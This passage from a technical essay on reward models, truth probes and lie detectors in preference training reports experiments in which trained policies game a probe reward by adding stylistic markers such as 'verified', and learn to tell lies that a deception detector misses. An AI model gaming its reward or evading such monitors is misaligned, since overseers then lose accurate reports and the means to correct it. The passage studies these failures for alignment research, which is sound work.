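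Judges and reward models also make different errors. A judge reads both answers together and may reverse its choice when their order is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that activations before the verdict predict these reversals in four judges, though it doesn't claim that the judges use this signal. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect its ranking, but the model also can't use one answer to detect a mistake in the other.

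Judges could nonetheless help with the missing experiment on reward models. A researcher could prompt the original language model, before reward training, to judge the same pairs that the finished reward model scores. If the original model chose the correct answers where the reward model preferred the wrong ones, this would show that it could use the relevant information without a probe, so the information could not have come from a probe's labels.

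## Truth probes, and truth probes used as the reward

A developer can use a correctness probe in two ways. They can read its output, for instance to audit a reward model, choose among finished answers or warn the people who label preference data. They can also train a policy to raise that output, which makes the probe itself a reward model. There is much better evidence that the first use works than that the second does.

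### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are a problem for any probe meant to solve ELK, because people can't label the questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS relies on the logical fact that exactly one of "yes" and "no" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

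The method takes a question such as "Is the Earth round?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". A language model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token. The researcher then subtracts the average activation for each ending, as Maiya and colleagues did with judges, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

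(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

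CCS, like the unsupervised probes on judges, needs a few labels to determine its sign, because a probe that gave every falsehood a probability of 1 and every truth 0 would also have zero loss. Macijauskas reports that CCS was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than the models' own answers, but the results varied a lot between tasks. With one question-answering model, CCS classified film reviews with 94 per cent accuracy, against 95 per cent for a supervised probe. On QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, CCS reached 56 per cent and the supervised probe 89 per cent.

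### Other features satisfy the same conditions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS conditions as well as knowledge does. Let h be any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency loss is (h − h)² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even though its final answer is h, which in this example is only whether the question mentions an animal.

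A linear probe can behave like this only if the activations encode a particular combination of facts, because the probe must output 1 both when an animal question ends in "Yes" and when a question without an animal ends in "No". Subtracting the averages removes information about the ending alone, but not about this combination.

Models seem to encode such combinations in some cases. Farquhar and colleagues found settings in which unsupervised methods predicted a prominent feature other than knowledge. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to each prompt, CCS learned to tell the two words apart.

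Normalising further to remove every combination of a prompt feature and an answer would also remove truth, because the activations encode truth as such a combination. A completed text is true if a true statement ends in "Yes" or a false one ends in "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a more selective method, which sorts the activations into clusters and then normalises within each cluster. If one cluster holds all the "banana" prompts, the combination of "banana" and "Yes" is the same for every "Yes" activation in it. Subtracting the cluster's average "Yes" activation removes that combination but keeps truth, which varies within the cluster.

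Even with clustering, CCS can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A person who thinks a statement is true will usually think its negation false, so the simulator's answers are as consistent and confident as the translator's. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. They think it more than 95 per cent likely that CCS won't directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy, and 70 per cent likely that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't.

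The unsupervised probes on judges in the previous section share this weakness, since they also rely on the most prominent remaining feature being the right one. It usually was on those datasets, but the researchers needed labels to confirm this.

### Training a probe where answers are reliable

Another approach uses labels, but only for cases that people can check. Researchers tested it on "quirky" language models they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on prompts without Bob, where the models answered reliably, and applied the probes to prompts with Bob.

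During training, the correct answer and the model's own output agree, so a probe could learn to follow either. When Bob appears, the two differ, and the probes usually kept following the correct answer, especially those that read the middle layers.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's output separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95 without Bob and 0.45 with him. Recovering 89 per cent of that gap would give the probe an AUROC of about 0.90 on the prompts with Bob. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, the method recovered 75 per cent of the gap. A separate detector, which looks for unusual internal activity, flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

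For a reward model, the equivalent is to fit the reward head only to comparisons that raters could check, then use it on those they couldn't. In the worked example, a head fitted to all the comparisons put the correct answer 2.44 points ahead on the topic that raters usually checked and 0.94 points behind on the one they rarely checked. Discarding the second topic's comparisons, which are half the preference data, would improve the reward model if the backbone encodes correctness and polish in the same way for both topics, because the head would then put the correct answer 2.44 points ahead on both.

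The quirky models probably make this look easier than it would be with a reward model. They still had to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent, so fine-tuning encouraged them to preserve their knowledge. Training a reward model doesn't encourage this on topics that raters never check, so the developer should fit the head to a frozen backbone, or at least compare the results with one. The developer must also find out which comparisons raters could check, whereas in the experiment a single name marked the unreliable cases.

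A more basic difference is that the feature competing with truth in a reward model is what people tend to believe, rather than an artificial pattern of errors added by fine-tuning, as in the quirky models. A network trained on human writing probably represents people's beliefs in great detail. On comparisons that raters can check, the correct answer and the answer people believe are nearly always the same, so the reward head could learn either one. The results from quirky models are therefore encouraging about training on checkable cases, but they don't show that a reward head would learn what is true rather than what people believe.

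### A reward model made from a truth probe

Macijauskas, in a 2023 master's thesis at Cambridge, tried using truth probes to train a policy. The reward comes from a separate question-answering model called UnifiedQA-v2, in a version with 3 billion parameters:

1. The policy answers a question, and the system puts the resulting text into a template that asks whether the text is truthful.
2. The system completes the template once with "yes" and once with "no".
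3. UnifiedQA-v2 reads both versions, and the system records its activations at the last token, φ_yes and φ_no.
4. A linear probe with weights w converts the difference between them into a reward from 0 to 1.

reward = σ(w · (φ_yes − φ_no))

Macijauskas trained the probe on statements made from datasets with known answers, replacing the right answer with a wrong one about half the time. The unsupervised probes used VINC, a successor to CCS that also favours probes whose answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded. VINC runs much faster than CCS because it finds its direction by solving an equation instead of by gradient descent, and its accuracy was similar. The table gives the AUROC of both kinds of probe on the 3-billion-parameter model.

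| Statements made from | Unsupervised probe (VINC) | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets combined | 0.625 | 0.878 |
| Film reviews | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| QNLI | 0.536 | 0.940 |

The unsupervised probe was barely better than chance on QNLI, and using an 11-billion-parameter model only raised its AUROC to 0.582. Its AUROC on the combined data also varied with wording, from 0.546 to 0.663 across five versions of the truthfulness template. More training data made the unsupervised probe worse on QNLI, while the supervised probe kept improving up to about 10,000 examples.

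The first attempts at policy training failed. The policy was GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With an unsupervised probe on the combined data, the reward never rose above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the supervised probe on film reviews, the reward rose from 0.515 to more than 0.625, but the policy's accuracy fell from 52.9 to 51.8 per cent. The policy often wrote fragments such as "Let us know" instead of naming a sentiment. The probe's AUROC of 0.969 was measured on statements that contained a proper answer, so it did not show how well the probe would score nonsense. Macijauskas suggests that the supervised probe did more harm than the unsupervised one because its scores for the nonsense were closer to 0 and 1, which reinforced the nonsense more strongly.

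The later runs used QNLI and two versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Vicuna followed instructions well enough to answer mostly with "Yes" or "No". When it wrote anything else, the probe's reward was close to arbitrary, often very high or very low, and the policy sometimes learned to give such answers more often. Macijauskas therefore gave every answer other than "Yes" or "No" a fixed reward of −1. Accuracy before and after training was as follows:

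| Test | Vicuna 7B-v1.3 | Vicuna 7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI, with the prompt used in training | 58.3% → 81.2% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| QNLI, with the standard prompt | 55.8% → 60.3% | 68.5% → 70.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.0% → 48.6% | 49.9% → 51.4% |

Accuracy rose by 22.9 and 18.0 percentage points with the training prompt but by only 4.5 and 2.0 points with the standard prompt, so much of the improvement depended on the prompt's wording. Macijauskas takes the gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, as a sign that the models became more broadly truthful. This is weak evidence, because 1.5 points is about a dozen of the benchmark's 817 questions, and there were no repeated runs or comparisons with another kind of fine-tuning.

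The training was also unstable. Every run broke down before completing one pass through the roughly 95,000 training items, when the trained parameters turned into invalid numbers and the model began to write nonsense. Macijauskas did not find the cause. The results come from copies saved earlier, after about 4,000 and 8,000 items, so the thesis can't show what longer training against the probe would have done.

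### Whether the gain came from latent knowledge

The reward came from UnifiedQA-v2 and a supervised probe trained on 10,000 labelled QNLI examples. UnifiedQA-v2 had also been trained on SQuAD, the question-answering dataset from which QNLI was made. Training Vicuna on these scores may therefore have merely passed on information from the labels.

Two comparisons would help to separate the explanations. First, a researcher could fine-tune Vicuna directly on the same 10,000 labels. If that worked as well as the probe's reward, using the activations would have added nothing. Second, they could use UnifiedQA-v2's own "yes" and "no" probabilities as the reward. The probe would have to do better than those probabilities to suggest that it used knowledge missing from the model's output.

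The thesis also doesn't test whether reward models have latent knowledge, because Macijauskas never probed a preference-trained model. The results show that a probe can supply a usable reward, but not that an existing reward model has knowledge it doesn't use.

The restriction to "Yes" and "No" made the problem easier too. A policy that fully maximised this reward would always give whichever of the two answers the probe scored higher, so it would be exactly as accurate as the probe's ranking of those answers. It couldn't find some other answer that the probe wrongly scored even higher, whereas a policy that writes whole paragraphs could.

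### Choosing among finished answers

It is safer to leave the policy alone and use the probe to select from its answers. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* describes SWIFT, a linear reward model that reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. For each token t, it combines the activations from every layer and computes a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

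R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t

The weights let the score depend more on the tokens that matter most for correctness. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, while competing reward models have 7 billion or more. SWIFT was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset, each with eight sampled solutions labelled by whether they reached the reference answer.

The table shows how often each reward model's choice was correct on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a single sampled solution was correct 47.2 per cent of the time.

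| Reward model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 52.2% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned on the same data | 51.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% |

The last row is a control that the thesis lacked. EurusRM-7B, which reads the text of the solutions, did worse than SWIFT even after fine-tuning on the relevant questions and solutions. Access to the labelled data therefore doesn't seem to explain all of SWIFT's advantage on MATH. On grade-school problems the advantage nearly disappeared, with SWIFT averaging 89.0 per cent and the fine-tuned EurusRM-7B 88.4.

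Selection can also amplify a scorer's mistakes. In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got 53.0 per cent of grade-school problems right with a single attempt. When the reward model Math-Shepherd-7B chose among several of the Llama model's solutions, its choices were correct 54.8 per cent of the time with 4 solutions, 49.8 per cent with 16 and 43.4 per cent with 64. A larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that Math-Shepherd scored very highly. SWIFT mostly kept improving up to 64 solutions, but it might not hold up in a much larger pool.

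### Training a policy against its own probe

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course report, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used the same kind of probe to select answers and to train a policy. Their task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target. A short program, the verifier, can check every answer exactly.

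They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on the verifier's scores. After this training, a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.980 whether the answer would be correct, up from 0.904 before. They found no sign that the model was concealing better answers. In 490 cases it wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one, and the probe's average output fell from 0.86 at the correct equation to 0.15 at the wrong one.

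Yeung and Ramaswamy then tried or proposed several uses for the probe.

| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 answers | Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% |
| Answer only when the probe is confident, about half the time | 98% of the answers given were correct |
| Only reward, starting from the verifier-trained model | Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 32.1% during training |
| Multiply the probe's output by the verifier's score | 61.1% accuracy, against 58.3% with the verifier alone |
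| Train on the four of eight answers that the probe ranks highest, with the verifier's score as the reward | 59.8% accuracy, against 58.3% |
| Baseline subtracted from the verifier's score | Argued to be safe, but not tested |

With the probe as the only reward, its average output and the model's accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps. By step 60, the probe's output had reached 0.95 while accuracy had dropped to 39 per cent. After 100 steps, the probe's output was 0.99 and accuracy was 32 per cent, a loss of 25 percentage points. In a later evaluation, the loss was 31 points. In a second run, which started from the model before verifier training, accuracy fell from 29 to 7 per cent.

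In the second run, the policy raised its reward by adding stylistic markers to its answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such markers, including "step by step", numbered steps and words like "verified". Under verifier training, 15 per cent of answers had at least three of them, and the count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After training on the probe, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One answer used all four numbers correctly, but its expression, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), equals 84 instead of the required 25.

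They conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences the policy's training. That fits the table, but the exact verifier could explain the results equally well, because every training method that avoided the collapse kept it as a reward. When the two scores are multiplied, for example, a wrong answer can never earn more than 0.1, however high its probe score. Reward modelling is largely for tasks without such a verifier, where a developer could use the selection methods but not the training methods that made the probe safe. Human ratings could replace the verifier, but the limit would then fail for mistakes that the raters miss.

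The gains from the two tested combinations were also not statistically significant when the analysis counted one answer per problem. The collapse was large enough that its direction isn't in doubt, but the evidence comes from one small model, one task and two runs. Yeung and Ramaswamy confirmed that the probe works for selection at 1.5 billion parameters, but they didn't repeat the reward experiment at that size.

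### Why an accurate probe can fail as a reward

An AUROC is an average over a particular collection of answers, and training changes the collection. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. The probe scores every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.1, except for one wrong answer in a thousand, which it scores 1.0. The probe's AUROC is 0.999, and an ordinary test set could easily miss the exceptions.

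Suppose a developer either uses the probe to choose among the policy's answers or trains the policy to the exact optimum with a drift penalty of strength β.

| Use of the probe | Share of final answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.8% |
| Best of 64 | 3% |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Training, β = 0.02 | 13% |
| Training, β = 0.01 | 96% |

About one in 2,000 of the policy's answers is exceptional, so a pool of 16 rarely contains one. Training can make such answers common if the penalty is weak. At a β of 0.01, an advantage of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, which more than offsets its original rarity. With a strong enough penalty, training is as safe as selection in this example. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a coefficient of 0.001 and Macijauskas started from 0.2, though their software may measure the divergence differently. Training of the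 Countdown policy stopped after 100 steps, before the policy reached the optimum, but the weak penalty would have done little to limit the effect of training.

Real probes have a systematic flaw, not just a few unlucky exceptions. In the Countdown data, careful-looking reasoning and correct answers tended to occur together, so a probe could reduce its training loss by detecting the style. That helped on natural answers, where the style was real evidence of correctness. Once the style was rewarded, the policy used it everywhere, so it no longer indicated that an answer was correct. Any feature that merely correlates with correctness can fail in this way if the policy can produce it more easily than a correct answer.

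Optimisation can also lead the policy to produce text unlike the probe's training data, such as GPT-2 XL's fragments and Vicuna's stray answers. Training doesn't determine a linear probe's output on such text, and a linear function doesn't inherently give unfamiliar activations low scores. The fixed penalty worked for Vicuna because a program could recognise every invalid answer, which isn't possible when the policy writes free text.

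Another risk, when the probe reads the policy's own activations, is that training changes how the model represents its answers instead of making them correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for this by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer. Before training on the probe, this affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After training, at one strength, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one.

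They take this to mean that training gave the direction a causal role, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was 25.3 per cent with the probe's direction added, 17.0 per cent with a random direction added and 23.7 per cent with nothing added, so most of the 8.3-point difference between the two directions came from the random direction lowering accuracy. With roughly 100 prompts per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. A separate frozen model, like the one that supplied the reward in the thesis, avoids this risk but not the others.

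All of this also applies to a linear reward head, which computes the same kind of function as a truth probe. Correctness labels remove the error in the worked example, but a policy can still find wrong answers that the head scores too highly.

A developer can reduce the risk by training the probe on answers in which style and correctness vary independently. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest this but didn't test it. The developer can also label some of the policy's newest answers at regular intervals and retrain the probe on them. Both methods require correct labels, so they protect the reward best on questions that people can check. On other questions, the developer would see only the probe's output, which rose to 0.99 in the Countdown runs while accuracy collapsed.

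## Lie detectors in the labelling of preference data

The accuracy of the Countdown model collapsed when a probe's output became its only reward. A developer can instead use a probe one step earlier, to decide which answers a careful rater should check. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with lie detectors, which are classifiers trained to flag deceptive answers. They call the method SOLiD, for "scalable oversight via lie detector". It has four steps:

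1. Careful, expensive raters mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector on a language model's activations for those answers.
3. The detector scores the remaining answers. Careful raters judge those that score above a threshold, and cheap raters judge the rest.
4. A reward model learns from the resulting comparisons, and a policy trains on its scores.

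The detector is not used after the third step, so it can influence the policy only through the labels. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving ordinary raters a "deception alarm" amounts to the same method, with the same people acting as both kinds of rater. They expect developers to try something like it because careful raters are so expensive. But the method doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since the highest-rated answer is still a lie that the detector misses.

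### DolusChat and its simulated raters

For the experiments, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations. In each one, the prompt gives several facts, a user asks a question, and there are two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt. In one conversation, an internal log records that a fault led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies it.

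Five per cent of the pairs are for training the detector and setting its threshold, another 5 per cent are for testing the finished policy, and the remaining 58,500 become the preference data. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.993. Lowering the threshold raises the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, but also makes it flag more truthful answers.

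The raters are simulated. A program prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time, and the truth to a detected lie 88 per cent of the time. (The paper's text gives 95 per cent for the second figure, but its reward values imply 88.)

Anyone who read the whole prompt could spot the lies in DolusChat, so the dataset can't show whether activations reveal things that people can't find out. It tests what a policy learns when cheap raters are easy to fool and the detector is good but imperfect.

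### When lying pays on average

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73 per cent preference for the lie corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, in the lie's favour. An 88 per cent preference for the truth corresponds to a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99, in the truth's favour. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average advantage of lying is

0.99(1 − t) − 1.99t = 0.99 − 2.98t

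This is positive only if *t* is below 0.33, so lying is rewarded on average only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The detection rate works much like the checking rate in the earlier worked example. If the reward model can't predict which lies the detector catches, it fits the pooled choices instead, and the break-even rate rises to about 38 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the policy cannot choose lies that the detector will miss. But *t* is the rate at which the detector catches lies in the dataset, and the policy will write its own. If the detector predictably misses some kinds of lies, a policy that tells only those gains 0.99 more each time than it would by telling the truth, even if the detector catches 90 per cent of the lies in the dataset.

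Random checks would satisfy the assumption, because no policy can predict them. Cundy and Gleave estimate that SOLiD needs about 54,600 careful judgements for 120,000 answers when its detector catches 80 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of truthful answers. That is 46 per cent of the answers, so checking the same number at random would also have removed the incentive to lie.

SOLiD saves effort when lies are rarer. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and the developer trains a detector on only 300 lies. By the paper's formula, SOLiD then needs 18,000 careful judgements. The detector would still catch 80 per cent of lies, while the same number of random checks would catch 15 per cent, too few to stop the policy from gaining by lying. But a policy can learn to evade the detector, which it can't do with random checks.

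### Exploration, detector accuracy and the drift penalty

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training the policy. GRPO, the on-policy method, samples eight answers to each prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO, the off-policy method, trains the policy directly on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The table compares the average advantage of lying, calculated from the unrounded gaps of 1 and 2, with how often three of the trained policies lied on 100 test prompts.

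| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Average advantage of lying | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy (GRPO) | 57% | −0.71 | 93% |
| On-policy (GRPO) | 95% | −1.85 | 8% |
| Off-policy (DPO) | 82% | −1.46 | 15% |

The first policy lied almost every time, although the average lie in its training data scored well below the truth. In general, policies trained on-policy gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time when the detector's true positive rate was below about 70 per cent, and were mostly honest when it was above 90 per cent. Off-policy training kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic true positive rates, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse.

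The average is a poor guide to on-policy training because the policy explores. Among eight answers to the same prompt, a lie of a kind the detector tends to miss can score higher than the truthful answers, and training then makes such lies more common. Off-policy training uses one fixed pair of answers per prompt. The policy can learn from these pairs roughly how often raters favour lies, but it has much less chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

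The off-policy result may be partly due to DPO changing the policy less. The original Llama model already lied in 22 per cent of its answers. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually performs somewhat worse than on-policy methods at ordinary tasks, and a method that learns raters' preferences less well will also learn less from their mistakes.

The drift penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With on-policy training and a true positive rate of about 70 per cent, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, and a larger β reduced deception towards zero. With a true positive rate of about 90 per cent, β made much less difference. The starting model here was mostly honest, and the penalty would presumably offer less protection with one that was already deceptive.

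Evasion was also incomplete, since many of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above the truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for evasion with a separate monitor that is not used in labelling.

### How the detector's blind spots reach the policy

Even a very good detector would not be enough to keep the policy honest if the reward model learned exactly which lies the detector misses. Suppose the starting policy lies 22 per cent of the time, the detector catches 99 per cent of those lies, and the reward model scores every answer exactly as the labels imply. At the exact optimum with β at 0.1, the default in these experiments, the odds of a missed lie against a truthful answer rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Missed lies then make up about 98 per cent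 of the policy's answers.

The actual policy trained using a detector with a 95 per cent true positive rate lied only 8 per cent of the time. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, but Cundy and Gleave also think the reward model didn't learn to recognise the few lies the detector missed. Only about 2,900 of the 58,500 pairs contain a missed lie at that rate, compared with about 25,000 at a true positive rate of 57 per cent.

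To test this explanation, they trained a second reward model on the underlying reward values instead of the noisy choices, which made the difference between caught and missed lies easier to learn. It correctly scored about 70 per cent of missed lies when the detector's true positive rate was around 60 per cent, about 35 per cent when it was 88 per cent, and almost none when it was close to 100 per cent. With this reward model, the detector had to be more accurate before the policies became honest.

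The more accurate reward model generally produced less honest policies, because it predicted flawed labels more accurately. It scored nearly all truthful answers correctly whatever the detector's true positive rate, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain why it gave high scores to lies the detector missed. In ELK terms, it simulated a rater with a lie detector, including the cases where both the rater and the detector fail.

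Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole effect. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35 to 55 per cent, while the policy's deception rate rose from about 25 to 90 per cent. A modest change could produce such a sharp rise, as it did near the break-even checking rate in the worked example, but the experiments don't establish what caused this one.

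### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. A fixed β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted β during training to keep every policy at about the same KL divergence from its starting point.

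It was unclear in advance how model size would affect undetected deception, because larger models make better lie detectors but also make reward models that can learn the raters' weaknesses from fewer examples. With a true positive rate of 99 per cent during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent at 405 billion. An answer counted as undetected deception if it was deceptive and scored below a fixed threshold used for every policy.

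The 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. For Llama, the downward trend remains statistically significant without that run at true positive rates of at least 80 per cent. For Qwen, the trend is clear at rates of 90 and 99 per cent and absent at 70 per cent or below.

Part of the improvement comes from the models themselves. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 per cent of the time and the largest less than 20 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues used regressions to compare two predictors of a policy's final deception rate: the starting model's deception rate and the strength of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

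When the lie detector's true positive rate was 80 per cent or lower, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly. At higher rates there was no clear trend. Larger policies ended up more honest partly because they started out more honest, and a future model with its own reasons to deceive might not start out that way.

The measured rates also depend on the judge. Both studies used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer was deceptive, but the later one used stricter instructions that counted misleading omissions. For one policy trained with a lie detector whose true positive rate was 70 per cent, the older instructions gave a deception rate of 57.5 per cent and the stricter ones gave 74 per cent. A person labelled the 33 answers on which the two versions disagreed, and agreed with the stricter version on 28 of them. The 2025 figures for trained policies may therefore be too low.

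### Removing the careful raters

In a variant called SOLiD-Defer, careful raters still label the detector's training data, but they don't review the answers it flags. Those answers all get a low reward instead. With a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this saves about 48,600 careful judgements.

Cundy and Gleave found that the version without careful raters worked about as well up to a true positive rate of 90 per cent, but that deception rose again beyond that. They suggested that more truthful answers were being wrongly penalised, which gave the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce the rise. In their runs, both versions led to undetected deception in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of answers once the true positive rate reached 90 per cent, and removing the careful raters caused no statistically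 significant increase.

The two versions differ only in how they treat truthful answers that the detector flags, and there were few of these. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the detector flagged only 10.3 per cent of truthful answers even when its threshold was low enough to catch every lie. The cheaper version also worked with a poorly matched detector that flagged about half of the truthful answers, which is harder to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that plainly honest answers may have received higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this. With so few runs per condition, the lack of a significant difference is only modest evidence that the two versions are equally safe.

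### Detectors outside their training data

A developer who has no labelled lies for the task must train the detector on another dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with MASK, which contains questions asked under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, a set of simple factual statements. The table shows how many truthful DolusChat answers each detector flagged when it caught 90 per cent of the lies.

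| Detector trained on | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

The policies trained with these detectors were about as honest as before. Labelling would cost more, however, because with Qwen about half of the truthful answers would go to careful raters. A developer with no labels for the new task also could not measure the true positive rate there, and so could not tell whether a given threshold was strict enough.

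The same problem arose when the detector was trained on answers from other companies' models and then judged the model's own. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the detector on the model's own answers mostly fixed this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar weakness in detectors they fine-tuned on lies from open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely did better than models only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

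A more serious gap appeared in spontaneous lies. To collect deceptive answers from the models themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed them to deceive, but the models sometimes lied without the instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 per cent of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Both rates are far below the break-even detection rate of one third, so lies like these would gain reward on average. The problem was not visible in the overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 because spontaneous lies were less than a tenth of the total.

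Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some may hardly count as lies. Still, developers care most about the lies a model tells unprompted, and a detector's accuracy on instructed lies is a poor estimate of how many unprompted lies it would catch.

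### Better labels compared with a direct reward

Using the detector on labels has two advantages over rewarding its output directly. A careful rater can overrule a false alarm, whereas a direct reward would penalise the truthful answer. The policy also gets its scores only from a reward model, whose information about the detector comes from a limited number of noisy comparisons. That was too little for the policy to learn to evade a detector that missed few lies, but it still learned to evade one that missed many.

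Neither study trained a policy directly on the detector's output for comparison, so the size of these advantages is unknown. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a strong enough drift penalty, or a suitably weighted probe penalty, prevented evasion even with deception probes in the training loop. The drift penalty and the detector's quality may matter more than where in the process the developer uses the detector.

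The second advantage may also shrink as datasets grow. A detector that catches 99 per cent of lies misses 585 in 58,500 pairs. In 5.85 million pairs it would miss 58,500, more than twice as many as in the run where the policy lied 93 per cent of the time. Missed lies would still be only 1 per cent of the total, and the experiments don't separate the effect of their number from that of their share. Training reward models on datasets of different sizes at a fixed true positive rate would separate the two effects.

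The developer should therefore keep collecting correct labels for some of the policy's newest answers, as with a truth probe used as the reward. Here, the developer should choose those answers at random from the ones the detector didn't flag, which would also allow an estimate of how many lies the detector now misses.

If even the best raters would accept a false answer, they can't label it as false to train the detector, and they can't correct the comparison when the detector flags the answer. SOLiD can therefore improve the labels only where a careful rater can recognise the lie.

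## When the trained model knows and the reward does not

When no rater can recognise a lie, a developer has to look for the truth inside a network, and the reward model may be the wrong network to search. The policy wrote the answer, often after working through the problem, so it may have information that never reached the reward model. Probing the reward model or refitting its head could not recover that information.

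The clearest cases come from training without a reward model. A short program that checks answers and assigns rewards has no activations, so any knowledge beyond what it checks must be in the policy.

### Paying for a claim that nobody verified

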